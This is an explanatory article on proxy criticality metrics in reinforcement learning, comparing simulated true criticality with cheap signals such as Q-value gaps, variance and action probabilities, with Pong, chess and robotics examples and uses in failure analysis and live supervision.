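# Proxy criticality metrics in reinforcement learning: estimating how much a decision matters without simulation

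## What makes one decision matter more than another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. An agent that plays a game or steers a vehicle makes thousands of decisions in a row, and only a few of them have much effect on how the task ends. Researchers use the word criticality for how much the choice of action at a given moment changes the outcome. The direct way to measure criticality is to simulate what would follow from other choices, but this usually takes too long while the agent is running. A proxy criticality metric is a substitute that a program can compute quickly from present and past observations, without simulation, and that should be high when criticality is high.

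The usual illustration is Pong, an early video game modelled on table tennis, in which each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. A wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away, because the paddle has time to come back, but it can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used this example in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* to explain why an attacker need not tamper with every image an agent receives. In five Atari games, attacking only at steps where the agent strongly preferred one action to another reduced its reward as much as attacking at every step, with about a quarter of the interventions. People also judge some Pong positions to matter more than others. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) showed six positions to 72 people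 recruited online, who agreed that only two were critical. In the other four, the paddle had plenty of time to reach the ball.

Driving is less clear-cut. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway with no other vehicles nearby, where it does not matter whether the car speeds up slightly or turns slightly. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls nearly the same situation critical, because a driver who suddenly turns the wheel on an empty straight road may hit a wall. The conclusions differ because the first example considers only small corrections, while the second considers a violent one. Any measure of criticality therefore has to specify the alternative actions, and also how many steps the deviation lasts. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, specify both by replacing the agent's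 next n actions with uniformly random ones, and they call the expected loss true criticality. *CARL* (2025) applies a similar idea to language-model agents that search the web.

### The vocabulary, through one game of Pong

At every step the game has a state, which consists of the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, and the score. The agent receives only an observation, which in Atari games is typically a short stack of recent video frames, since a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Many papers use "state" for both. The agent then takes an action, simplified here to up, down or stay. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. An episode is one complete run of the task. In Pong, an episode ends when one player has 21 points, which can take thousands of steps.

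The reward is the number that the game hands back after each action: +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 otherwise. Since most steps bring a reward of 0, the next reward is a poor guide to how well the agent is doing. Training aims instead at a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number no greater than 1, and Grushin and colleagues used 0.99. With that value, a point lost ten steps from now counts as 0.90 of a point, a point lost 100 steps from now as 0.37, and a point lost 459 steps from now as 0.01.

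A Q-value is the expected return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Each action has its own Q-value, so when the ball is at the paddle, "up" may have a high Q-value and "down" a low one. A state has only one value, which is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from that state onward. A rollout is a simulated continuation of an episode from a chosen moment. To run one, a researcher saves the game with the ball in mid-flight, forces the paddle down instead of up, lets the policy play on, and adds up the discounted rewards.

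Agents differ in which of these quantities their networks output. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan et al., 2018) introduced APE-X, which is value-based in its Atari version. Its network outputs an estimated Q-value for every action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) introduced A3C, which is policy-based. Its network outputs a probability for every action and one estimate of the state's value, but no Q-values.

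The available proxies depend on the agent's algorithm. With APE-X, an observer can use the gap between the best and worst Q-values, but with A3C, the observer must use the gap between action probabilities. Both gaps are calculated from a network's estimates, which can be wrong.

### Value, uncertainty and the chance of error

Criticality is different from how good the situation is, though the two are easy to confuse. The table below gives invented Q-values for three moments in Pong, for an agent that always takes the best action. The last column is the expected loss if one random action replaces the agent's choice, calculated as the best Q-value minus the average Q-value of the three actions.

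| Moment | Up | Stay | Down | Value of the state | Expected loss from one random action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Ball at the paddle, only "up" reaches it | 0.50 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Ball already past the paddle | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

The agent's prospects are equally good when the ball is far away and when it is at the paddle, but only the moment at the paddle is critical. Once the ball has passed the paddle, the agent's prospects are much worse, and its action at that step makes no difference.

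Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built this distinction into a network in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One part estimates the value of the state, and another estimates the advantage of each action, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. They trained the network on Enduro, a driving game, and mapped which parts of the screen influenced each estimate. The value estimate depended on the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage estimates depended strongly on the picture when a car was immediately in front, but only a little when the road ahead was clear.

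Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied millions of chess endgame positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for such positions, so every legal move can be checked. They count a move as a blunder if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out every position in which the player to move was already losing, because no move there can make the result worse, and so by this measure its criticality is zero.

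Uncertainty is harder to separate from criticality, because several proxies rely on a link between the two. A policy may assign nearly equal probabilities to up, down and stay because the agent has not learned which is right, or because the choice does not matter. Huang and colleagues trained their agents with a method that rewards random behaviour as well as task success, so the agents learn to act randomly where the action has little effect on the return and purposefully where it has a large effect. For such an agent, nearly equal probabilities when the ball is far away are a sign that the choice matters little. If a barely trained agent had the same probabilities with the ball at its paddle, it would mean that the agent does not know which action is right when the choice matters.

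A policy's confidence is also an unreliable guide to how much a decision matters. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary training, which rewards only the return, can produce a policy that is nearly deterministic in every state. Treating confidence as a sign of importance would then mark every state as critical. Lin and colleagues limit their argument to a "well-trained" agent, which is an important qualification.

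The chance that an agent will err is separate from the danger of the decision it faces. Anderson and colleagues measured the danger of a chess position as the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the probability that a random move would be a blunder, and compared it with how often players actually blundered. In a simple model that fitted the results fairly well, a player is c times as likely to pick a given sound move as a given blunder, with c about 15 for amateurs on an internet server and about 100 for players in top international tournaments. A position where half the moves are blunders is equally dangerous for both groups, but the model gives an error rate of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the tournament players.

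On average, players make more errors in positions where a larger share of the available moves are blunders. Among the amateurs, raising that share by 0.2 affected the error rate more than a difference of 600 rating points, which is a very large gap in skill. But this relationship fails in particular positions, and in a few common ones stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The share of blunders is also related to true criticality but differs from it, because it ignores how bad each blunder is.

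An agent can also be certain to err when criticality is low. Suppose a flawed Pong agent always moves down when the ball comes from the top corner, so it misses every such ball. Random moves could hardly do worse and might do better. If criticality is measured as the loss from replacing the agent's moves with random ones, it is zero or negative here, even though the agent is about to lose a point.

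### Why anyone wants the measurement

One of the two uses Grushin and colleagues give for criticality measures is analyzing failures after the fact. An analyst may want to know where an agent went wrong when it lost a game, or when it sent a shipment on detours that delayed it by 20 hours. The episode may have thousands or even millions of steps. A good criticality measure would pick out the few decisions that most affected the result, so the analyst could study those closely.

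The other use is live supervision. A team overseeing several drones or self-driving trucks cannot give each one full attention all the time. If a measure rises when a wrong action would have serious consequences, the team can focus on the vehicle whose measure has risen.

Earlier research on teaching agents also faced limited attention. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor limited how many times a teacher agent could advise a student agent, and found that the same amount of advice had different effects on learning depending on when the student received it. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) objected that such schemes assume the teacher watches constantly, an assumption that may not hold for people because monitoring takes mental effort.

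This kind of warning doesn't include advice on what to do. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor telling a student to watch out for an obstacle without suggesting which way to steer.

There are reasons other than criticality to call a human. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists several moments when human attention is most informative for robots. One is the moment before an irreversible contact, which is close to criticality. Another is when the robot is in a state its policy hasn't been trained on, which has more to do with uncertainty. Whether to alert a supervisor also depends on what they already know. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes a learned display for a person in charge of four drones. In one example, a drone faced dangerous wind while one of its rotors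 was recovering from a fault. The display highlighted the rotor but not the wind, because the simulated user already knew about the wind. The assessment is preliminary, but it suggests that a high criticality reading is at most one input to an alert.

Live supervision also rules out simulation at each step, because it takes too long and requires a suitable simulator. In the set-up of Grushin and colleagues, a rollout must cover 459 steps before the remaining rewards become negligible, and each estimate needs one undisturbed rollout and at least ten with random actions. Judging a single decision for a single value of n therefore takes at least 5,049 simulated steps. Horgan and colleagues ran their Atari agents at roughly 35 decisions per second on one processor core. At that pace, the judgement would take about two and a half minutes, which is too late to intervene in the game. More processors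 would shorten the wait, but the method would still need a simulator that can start from the present moment, and a real truck on the road can't be reset to the same state for repeated runs.

An analyst working from a recording can wait for simulations to run, but an episode of 3,000 steps would need about 15 million simulated steps. This is a reason to narrow the search first with a proxy that takes little compute.

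A proxy gives a false negative when it rates a moment as unimportant although its true criticality is high, and a false positive when it does the reverse. For example, a false negative occurs when a network gives "up" and "down" nearly the same Q-value although only one of them will reach the ball. Huang and colleagues use the same two terms to compare the states that a policy treats as critical with those that a human expert considers critical, so their standard is human judgement rather than simulation. Their example of a false negative is a self-driving car whose policy does not treat stopping at a red light as critical.

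A false positive wastes an analyst's time on a harmless step or interrupts a supervisor's other work for no reason. If this happens often enough, the measure saves no attention. A false negative can lead an analyst to overlook the decision that lost the game. In live supervision, it means the supervisor isn't watching when the agent makes its mistake.

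## How is the true importance of a decision defined, and what does it cost to simulate?

Grushin and colleagues define true criticality as the difference between two expected returns. One is the return the agent can expect if it follows its policy from the present step, t, to the end of the episode. The other is the return it can expect if it first takes n random actions and then goes back to its policy:

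true criticality(t, n) = expected return under the policy − expected return with random actions at steps t to t + n − 1

Each random action is drawn uniformly from all the available actions, including the one the policy would have taken. Rewards from before step t are the same in both cases, so they cancel out. When n is 0, the criticality is 0. Criticality is measured in the task's units of reward, so in Pong a criticality of 0.5 means that the random actions lower the discounted score by half a point on average.

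### A single random action

When n is 1, Q-values are enough to work out the answer. The expected return under the policy is the Q-value of the action the policy takes, and the expected return after one random action is the average of all the Q-values:

true criticality(t, 1) = Q-value of the policy's action − average Q-value

If the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, this becomes the highest Q-value minus the average. The expected losses in the earlier Pong table follow this formula. Huang and colleagues had already used it in 2018, reasoning that a state is critical if acting randomly there gives a much worse result than acting optimally. They classified a state as critical when the difference exceeded a chosen threshold.

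The two formulas agree only if the Q-values are exact and the policy really does take the best action. Suppose it doesn't. The criticality is then lower by the amount that the agent's own mistake costs:

true criticality(t, 1) = (highest Q-value − average Q-value) − (highest Q-value − Q-value of the policy's action)

With the ball at the paddle, the first bracket is 0.66, as in the earlier table. A flawed policy that moves down loses 0.99 compared with moving up, so the criticality is 0.66 − 0.99 = −0.33. This is why the flawed Pong agent described earlier has a low criticality, so a value near zero does not show that the choice is unimportant.

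### Several random actions in a row

A longer disturbance adds up the losses from single actions. Each random action lowers the return that the agent could still expect if it went back to its policy at once, and the total loss is the discounted sum of these reductions:

true criticality(t, n) = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹cₙ₋₁

Here c₀ is the expected loss from one random action at the current position, c₁ is the expected loss from another random action at the resulting position, and so on. The choice of n therefore changes which moments look important. When the ball is far away, one random move causes almost no expected loss. After ten random moves, the ball is close and the paddle may only just be able to reach it, so the next random move causes a much larger expected loss.

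The loss also need not grow with n, because a term in the sum is negative wherever the policy does worse than a random action. Grushin and colleagues saw an effect of this kind in Pong. Random actions could leave their APE-X agent "confused" for some time after they ended, so that it lost a second point, and in some cases it was more likely to lose that point after 16 random actions than after 32. If the expected loss falls between n = 16 and n = 32, the policy must on average do worse than random actions at the positions reached in between. Perhaps the agent had rarely encountered such positions in training.

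### Measuring against perfect play

Grushin and colleagues considered and rejected several other definitions. One replaces the agent's policy with an optimal policy, which takes the best possible action at every step. Criticality would then depend only on the situation, and it could never be negative, since random actions cannot do better than optimal ones. But this definition requires first finding an optimal or near-optimal policy, which for most tasks is harder than the original problem.

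Chess endgames with few pieces are an exception, but Anderson and colleagues report that storing the results of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces takes more than a hundred terabytes. For most positions in an ordinary game, neither players nor computers can determine the result of perfect play. Even strong chess programs only estimate the value of each move, with no guarantee that the move they rate highest leads to a better result.

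Measuring a decision against perfect play also ignores the chance that the opponent will make a mistake. Anderson and colleagues describe a player with two moves that both lead to a draw if neither side errs, but one sets the opponent much harder problems. The two moves are equal under perfect play, even though the harder one to answer gives the player a better chance of winning in practice.

A definition tied to the agent's own policy also has the advantage of reflecting the agent's skill. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a basketball player with an opening for a three-point shot. The moment matters less for a novice, who will probably miss anyway, than for a professional. The paper leaves the optimal policy out of its definition because people are meant to supply the criticality scores, and they often do not know what the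 optimal policy is.

### Measuring the spread of outcomes

Other researchers measure how widely the results of different actions vary. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* made criticality proportional to the variance of the optimal Q-values across the available actions. In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020) used the Q-values of the agent's current policy instead. They took the variance of the return and subtracted the variance that remains once the action is known, which leaves the variance of the Q-values. They calculated this with every action equally likely.

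The subtraction matters when luck affects the return. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gains or loses 100, regardless of its action. The variance of the return is 10,000, but every action has a Q-value of 0, so the variance of the Q-values is 0. The version Grushin and colleagues discuss is the variance of the return itself when the agent takes random actions. In a task with chance events, this would mix luck with the effect of the agent's choice.

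Their main objection applies to both versions. In their example, an agent has 21 actions. The policy's action earns a reward of 100, and the other 20 each earn −100. They compare this with a case in which the rewards run from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and the policy again takes the action worth 100. The table below adds a third case, in which 20 actions earn 100 and one earns −100.

| Rewards of the 21 actions | Expected loss from one random action | Variance | Loss from the worst action |
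|---|---|---|---|
| One brings 100, twenty bring −100 | 190.5 | 1,814 | 200 |
| Evenly spaced from −100 to 100 | 100 | 3,667 | 200 |
| Twenty bring 100, one brings −100 | 9.5 | 1,814 | 200 |

Departing from the policy does the most damage in the first case, but the second has about twice the variance. The third has the same variance as the first, although its expected loss is only a twentieth as large. Variance cannot be used to tell whether a single action would save the agent or ruin it.

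Grushin and colleagues give the loss in the first case as 200, which assumes the agent always takes one of the other 20 actions. Under their own definition, the random draw picks the policy's action once in 21 times, so the average reward is (100 − 20 × 100) / 21, or about −90.5, and the loss is 190.5. In the second case they do average over all 21 actions, which gives a loss of 100. Excluding the policy's action would give 105. For a single random action, including the policy's own choice multiplies the loss by (number of actions − 1) / number of actions. This lowers the loss by about 5% with 21 actions and by a third with three.

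Variance can still be useful despite this weakness. Karino and colleagues tested it in a maze of 121 cells, where a column of cliffs with a single gap separates the start from the goal. The variance was highest at the gap. During training, they had the agent take the best action it knew 95% of the time in the tenth of states with the highest variance, and explore elsewhere. The median number of exploration steps it needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450. But the maze suits this measure well. At the gap, two of the four actions lead over a cliff, and when there are only two possible outcomes, variance is greatest if half the actions lead to each. If nearly all the actions were fatal, the variance would fall while the expected loss continued to rise.

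### Assuming the worst action

Another definition replaces the policy's action with the worst one, as Lin and colleagues did in their attacks on game-playing agents. An attacker would choose that action, so the loss it causes is the right quantity to measure when defending against attacks. But it is not very informative about ordinary errors. In all three cases in the table, the worst action causes a loss of 200.

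Finding the worst action is also difficult. Grushin and colleagues point out that the action the policy rates lowest may be harmless, in which case the measure would underestimate the danger. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a two-page account of the same method, uses uniform random actions because a policy's ratings may not reflect its own failings. Simulation could identify the worst action without relying on those ratings, but over several steps it would have to search for the worst sequence. With three actions, there are about 43 million sequences of 16 steps. A few dozen random sequences can give a fair estimate of the average loss, but they will probably not include the worst sequence.

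### Leaving out the discount

A user may care more about the points an agent loses than about a discounted sum. Grushin and colleagues keep the discount because the agent learned to maximize the discounted return, and they consider it unfair to judge the agent by a different standard. However, the discount makes criticality harder to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.99, a criticality of 0.37 could mean that the random actions are certain to lose a point 100 steps later, or that they have a 37% chance of losing one immediately. The discount also makes distant rewards so small that a simulation can stop early.

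### Should an unlikely action count?

All these definitions depend on which actions the agent is assumed to be able to take. Spielberg and Azaria illustrated this difficulty in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* with the empty straight road described earlier, which counts as critical only because the driver could suddenly swerve into a wall. Their 2022 revision, *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the variance might still be low because most of the driver's options, such as a modest turn or a change of speed, have no serious effect.

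How critical the road appears then depends on which actions the designer includes. Suppose hitting the wall carries a penalty of 100 and no other action carries a penalty. If the car has 21 steering positions and one of them leads into the wall, the average penalty for a random action is 4.8. If the designer allows only five positions and two of them are violent turns into a wall, the average is 40, although the road and the car are the same. The result also depends on how long the disturbance lasts. One steering command may last a fraction of a second, and random left and right turns partly cancel out, so random actions may never produce the sustained swerve assumed in the objection.

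*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* suggests giving plausible actions more weight by weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it, then calculating the variance. If the agent would almost never swerve, the swerve hardly affects the result. But if an agent always takes the same action in a given state, its weighted variance is zero everywhere, even with the ball at its paddle. The same weights cannot be used with expected loss, because if the "random" actions have the same probabilities as the policy's own, the disturbed agent behaves exactly like the undisturbed one and the loss is always zero.

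The weights therefore have to describe the errors an agent might make, which may not appear in its normal behaviour. The chess model of Anderson and colleagues is one possible source of such weights. If its ratio for amateurs applied to the table above, each harmless action would be 15 times as likely as each harmful one, and the expected loss would be about 114 in the first case and 0.7 in the third. The first case would then be about 170 times as critical as the third, compared with 20 times under uniform random actions.

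*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes networks trained to predict whether a person's next chess move will be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The training data contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. Such a prediction estimates how likely an error is, so it would still need to be combined with an estimate of how serious the error would be. It also requires a very large record of mistakes, which doesn't exist for a newly trained agent, and the agent's errors may look nothing like a person's.

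For robots that move continuously, limiting the size of the error is a simpler way to exclude the swerve. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines criticality as the worst loss that a small disturbance of the intended action can cause. Its method, SCRIM, applies to robot arms that learn by copying demonstrations. SCRIM trains a second program, the adversary, to make the arm fail by adding small disturbances, and a network to estimate the probability of failure. A state's score is how much that estimate rises when the adversary disturbs the demonstrated action. Each part of an action ranges from −1 to 1, and the largest disturbance allowed was 0.2 in one simulated task and 0.005 in three others.

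The two kinds of definition can identify different moments as critical. In a task where the arm grasps a hammer and drives in a nail, SCRIM's score was highest just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. A slight misalignment there can make the hammer fall. The variance of the Q-values and the gap between the highest and average Q-values both missed this phase and peaked during contact. Ciftci and colleagues argue that these two measures respond to arbitrary actions, including large ones that the robot would not take.

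Ciftci and colleagues then trained new policies that gave more weight to the states each measure rated as critical. Across the four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 61.5% with SCRIM, 49.2% with the variance, 46.0% with the highest Q-value minus the average, and 48.5% when all states had equal weight. This is evidence that small errors are the right ones to study when a robot is learning to imitate. It is weaker evidence about the definitions, because the older measures need accurate Q-values for every possible action, which Ciftci and colleagues also name as a disadvantage, and poor estimates could explain part of the gap. SCRIM's network also learns from runs in which the adversary acts at every step, so its score does not measure the loss from a single error followed by normal behaviour.

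A designer can also measure a decision's importance by replacing it with a default action. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) ranks decisions this way, and shows a run in which the policy still succeeds after the default has replaced its unimportant decisions. If the default is to hold the wheel straight, the empty road is no longer critical. However, this test only detects moments when the agent has to depart from the default, so it misses any moment when the default is safe but a small error in another direction is not.

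Uniform random actions require no error model or default action, and they do not share the policy's blind spots, so they are a reasonable standard for games with few actions. For driving, the right standard depends on the kind of failure that worries the user. A faulty steering motor can make a car swerve violently on an empty road, whereas a slightly inaccurate steering policy will not.

### The simulation, step by step

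With a definition settled, the expected loss still has to be estimated. An exact calculation would need to try every sequence of n actions. With three actions and n = 32 there are about 1.9 quadrillion sequences, so Grushin and colleagues estimate the average from a sample:

1. Run the agent normally up to step t and save the state of the game.
2. Let the policy play on for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and add up the discounted rewards.
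3. Go back to the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy play the rest of the horizon, and add up the discounted rewards again.
4. Repeat the third step with new random actions until the average is precise enough.
5. Subtract the average return of the disturbed runs from the return of the undisturbed run.

The second step needs only one run because the method assumes that the game is deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same result. If the game involves chance, the undisturbed run must also be repeated and its results averaged. The method also assumes that the simulator can save a state and return to it. If it can't, a program can still replay every action from the start of the episode, provided the game is deterministic, but this adds t steps to each trial. If neither assumption holds, the method does not work.

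Both Atari games met the two conditions, but the software that Grushin and colleagues used for one agent, APE-X, adds noise during play. The agent's Q-values can therefore differ slightly when it sees the same image twice. They still ran the undisturbed episode only once, reasoning that the game was deterministic. If the noise changes an action in that run and the point turns out differently, the same error enters every comparison with the disturbed runs, so adding more disturbed runs would not reduce it.

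### How far ahead the simulation has to run

Stopping at the horizon leaves out any loss that comes later. To estimate how much is missing, Grushin and colleagues assume that the expected loss of reward is the same at every future step. If that loss is d per step and h is the horizon, then:

total loss = d + γd + γ²d + … = d / (1 − γ)

loss after the horizon = γʰd / (1 − γ)

The missing share is the second quantity divided by the first, which is γʰ. For γ = 0.99 and a permitted error of 1%, h must be at least ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) = 458.2, so they used 459 steps. The horizon grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1, reaching 4,603 steps at γ = 0.999.

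Real losses are rarely spread so evenly. If a random move in Pong loses a point ten steps later and the game then continues as before, almost all the loss comes early and the cut-off causes little error. The assumption fails badly when the loss comes late. Suppose a wrong turn makes a truck miss a delivery deadline and the penalty arrives 600 steps later. A simulation of 459 steps would miss the entire loss, an error of 100% instead of the 1% given by the formula. The discount shrinks the penalty to 0.24% of its size, so an ordinary penalty would hardly count, but a penalty of 1,000 would still count as 2.4. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a limitation and recommend choosing a horizon long enough to make later rewards negligible.

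### How many trials are enough

The number of disturbed runs depends on how much their results vary. After each trial, the program calculates a 95% margin of error for the average loss and stops when the margin is no more than 0.2. It always runs at least ten trials. For large samples the required number is approximately:

number of trials = (1.96 × standard deviation / 0.2)²

This gives about 97 trials if the losses have a standard deviation of 1, and about 2,400 if the standard deviation is 5. At 459 steps per trial, 2,400 trials take about 1.1 million simulated steps to judge one moment for one value of n. Ten trials are enough only if the standard deviation is below about 0.28.

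The margin is a fixed amount of reward, so it is large compared with small losses. An estimate of 0.1 could come from a moment with a true criticality of 0 or of 0.3. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take 100 times as many trials.

The calculation also assumes that the losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Rare disasters break this assumption and can end the simulation too soon. In the third case in the table above, one action in 21 causes a loss of 200 and the rest cause none. There is a 61% chance that ten random draws all miss the harmful action. The losses and the calculated margin of error would then all be zero, and the program would stop and report a criticality of 0 when the true value is 9.5. This matters less in Pong because little is at stake in any one rally. If random actions lost a point 20% of the time, ten trials would miss this about 11% of the time. In a task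 with rare but severe accidents, the simulation could rate a dangerous moment as safe, and a proxy that correctly rated it as dangerous would appear to have given a false positive.

### What a week of computing bought

Grushin and colleagues simulated two games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider, with an APE-X agent and an A3C agent for each. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of the four combinations of game and agent, and examined one moment per episode with n set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With at least ten trials per value of n, the total was at least 240,000 disturbed runs and 110 million simulated steps. This took about a week on a desktop computer with an eight-core processor and one graphics card.

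The week produced results for 4,000 moments, about one every two and a half minutes, including the time to play the episodes. Atari games are comparatively fast to simulate. A detailed model of a truck in traffic would take longer per step, and chance events on the road would require repeated undisturbed runs as well.

One way to save time is to simulate fewer futures. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that exhaustive simulation is neither feasible nor necessary, and that a limited computing budget should go to the most likely future and to credible alternatives that could change whether the situation is safe. However, the average loss over these selected futures is not the expected loss from uniform random actions, unless the program corrects for how it selected them. The paper also cautions that comparing the selected futures does not by itself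 show that they are complete enough for safety-critical decisions.

A method that learns from ordinary runs does not need to return to a saved state. Ciftci and colleagues trained their adversary directly on a real robot arm, using 50 runs for stacking cubes and 150 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. The trained networks could then score the demonstrated states without further runs. But the adversary learns by making the robot fail, so the method may be unsuitable for machines that can damage themselves or injure people.

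## Which signals inside the agent can stand in for simulation?

Most proxies use the numbers that an agent's network already calculates for each action, which are Q-values in APE-X and probabilities in A3C. Combining these numbers adds almost no computation to running the agent. But different proxies combine them in different ways, and this can change which moments look important even if every number is exact.

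The table gives the values of six proxies for two example states with four actions each. In state X, the Q-values are 10, 9, 9 and 0, so three actions are good and one is very bad. In state Y, they are 10, 4, 4 and 4, so only one action is good. The action probabilities are a softmax of the Q-values, a formula explained below that gives better actions higher probabilities.

| Proxy | State X | State Y | Ranked as more critical |
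|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest Q-value | 10 | 6 | X |
| Variance of the Q-values | 16.5 | 6.75 | X |
| Highest minus average Q-value | 3 | 4.5 | Y |
| Highest minus lowest probability | 0.58 | 0.99 | Y |
| Highest minus lowest log-probability | 10 | 6 | X |
| Entropy in nats (low means critical) | 0.98 | 0.05 | Y |

If the agent takes the best action in both states, the true criticality for n = 1 is the highest Q-value minus the average Q-value. A random action reduces the return by 3 on average in X and by 4.5 in Y, so Y is more critical. Three of the six proxies wrongly rank X as more critical.

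### Gaps between Q-values

The Q-value range, which is the highest Q-value in a state minus the lowest, was used earlier in research on budgeted advice, the problem that Torrey and Taylor studied. In a method called importance advising, a teacher agent gives its limited advice in states where this range is large. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes the range as pessimistic because it assumes that the student will take the worst action. Grushin and colleagues used the same range as the proxy for their APE-X agents.

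The range does not determine the expected loss from a random action, but it does limit it. Call the range R and the number of actions A, and suppose that the agent takes the best action. The loss from any other action is the highest Q-value minus that action's Q-value. The best action loses 0, the worst loses R, and each of the remaining A − 2 actions loses something between 0 and R. The losses therefore add up to at least R and at most (A − 1)R. Since a random draw picks each action with probability 1/A, the average loss satisfies:

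R / A ≤ true criticality(t, 1) ≤ (A − 1)R / A

With four actions, the loss is at least a quarter of the range and at most three quarters. It is at the lower limit when one action is bad and the others are equally good, and at the upper limit when one action is good and the others are equally bad. X has a range of 10, so its limits are 2.5 and 7.5, and its true loss of 3 is near the lower limit. Y has a range of 6, so its limits are 1.5 and 4.5, and its true loss is 4.5. Y is therefore more critical than X even though its range is smaller.

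How much this can distort the ranking of states depends on the number of actions, A. With two actions, both limits equal half the range, so the range ranks every state correctly. With more actions, one state is certain to be more critical than another only if its range is more than A − 1 times as large. That factor is 2 for the three-action version of Pong and 17 for an Atari game that uses all 18 combinations of joystick and button.

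Huang and colleagues' measure, the highest Q-value minus the average, avoids this problem. It is in units of return, so a user can set the threshold by deciding how large an expected loss from one random action is worth flagging. They also used a formula based on probabilities, described below, but found the Q-value measure more reliable in practice.

A policy-based agent has no Q-values, but many such agents estimate the value of a state. Huang and colleagues suggest estimating each action's Q-value by simulating the action for one step and adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state. In Pong with three actions, this takes three simulated steps instead of thousands, but it still requires a simulator that can start from the current state.

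### Variance of the Q-values

The variance is the average squared distance of the Q-values from their mean:

variance = average of (Q-value − average Q-value)²

Variance squares each action value's distance from the mean, so extreme actions have a large influence on it. In X, the action worth 0 contributes 49 of the total squared distance of 66, or about three quarters of the variance. Variance is also in squared units of reward, so a user cannot tell from a variance of 16.5 how much the agent stands to lose.

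Spielberg and Azaria used the idea to speed up learning. In *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, criticality is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent adds it up over the states it visits. When the total reaches 1, the agent uses its current state to update its estimate for the earlier one. They suggest rescaling the variance to fit between 0 and 1 to obtain criticality without a person. This adds an assumption about how much variance counts as 1.

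A person can also write the criticality measure by hand. For Pong, the paper suggests setting criticality to 0 when the ball is moving away from the agent and raising it as an approaching ball gets closer. This rule needs no trained network, so errors in Q-values cannot affect it, but a designer would need to write a new rule for each task.

Karino and colleagues calculated the variance from the network's Q-values in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle to keep a ball in play. In their examples, the variance was high when the paddle still had to move to meet the ball, but low in a frame where the paddle would hit the ball whatever the agent did next. A rule based only on how close the ball was would have wrongly marked that frame as critical.

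As in their maze experiment, they treated a tenth of states as critical. In Breakout, the program cannot check every possible state, so it set the cut-off from the 1,000 most recently visited states and updated it every 1,000 steps. This kind of cut-off adapts to any scale of reward, but it marks about a tenth of states as critical even in a task where nothing is dangerous. Varying the share from 5% to 50% made no significant difference to their learning results.

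Exploring less in critical states, as in the maze, gave higher returns in Breakout than ordinary exploration after the first 2.5% of training. Karino and colleagues also tested Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and added a comparison agent that took the best known action about equally often but regardless of the variance. The agent guided by the variance did better from about step 740,000 of 2 million. This suggests that the variance helped identify states where caution was useful, but they did not measure simulated losses, so the result does not show that the variance matches them.

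### Action probabilities

Lin and colleagues started from the probabilities in a well-trained A3C agent. They reasoned that equal probabilities mean that every action is equally good, while a strong preference means that another action would reduce the reward. Their proxy is:

probability range = highest action probability − lowest action probability

They also studied agents trained with DQN, the value-based method on which APE-X builds. These agents have no action probabilities, so Lin and colleagues converted the Q-values with a softmax:

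probability of an action = e^(its Q-value / T) / sum of e^(Q-value / T) over all actions

T is the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the best action, and a high one makes the probabilities nearly equal. Lin and colleagues used T = 1.

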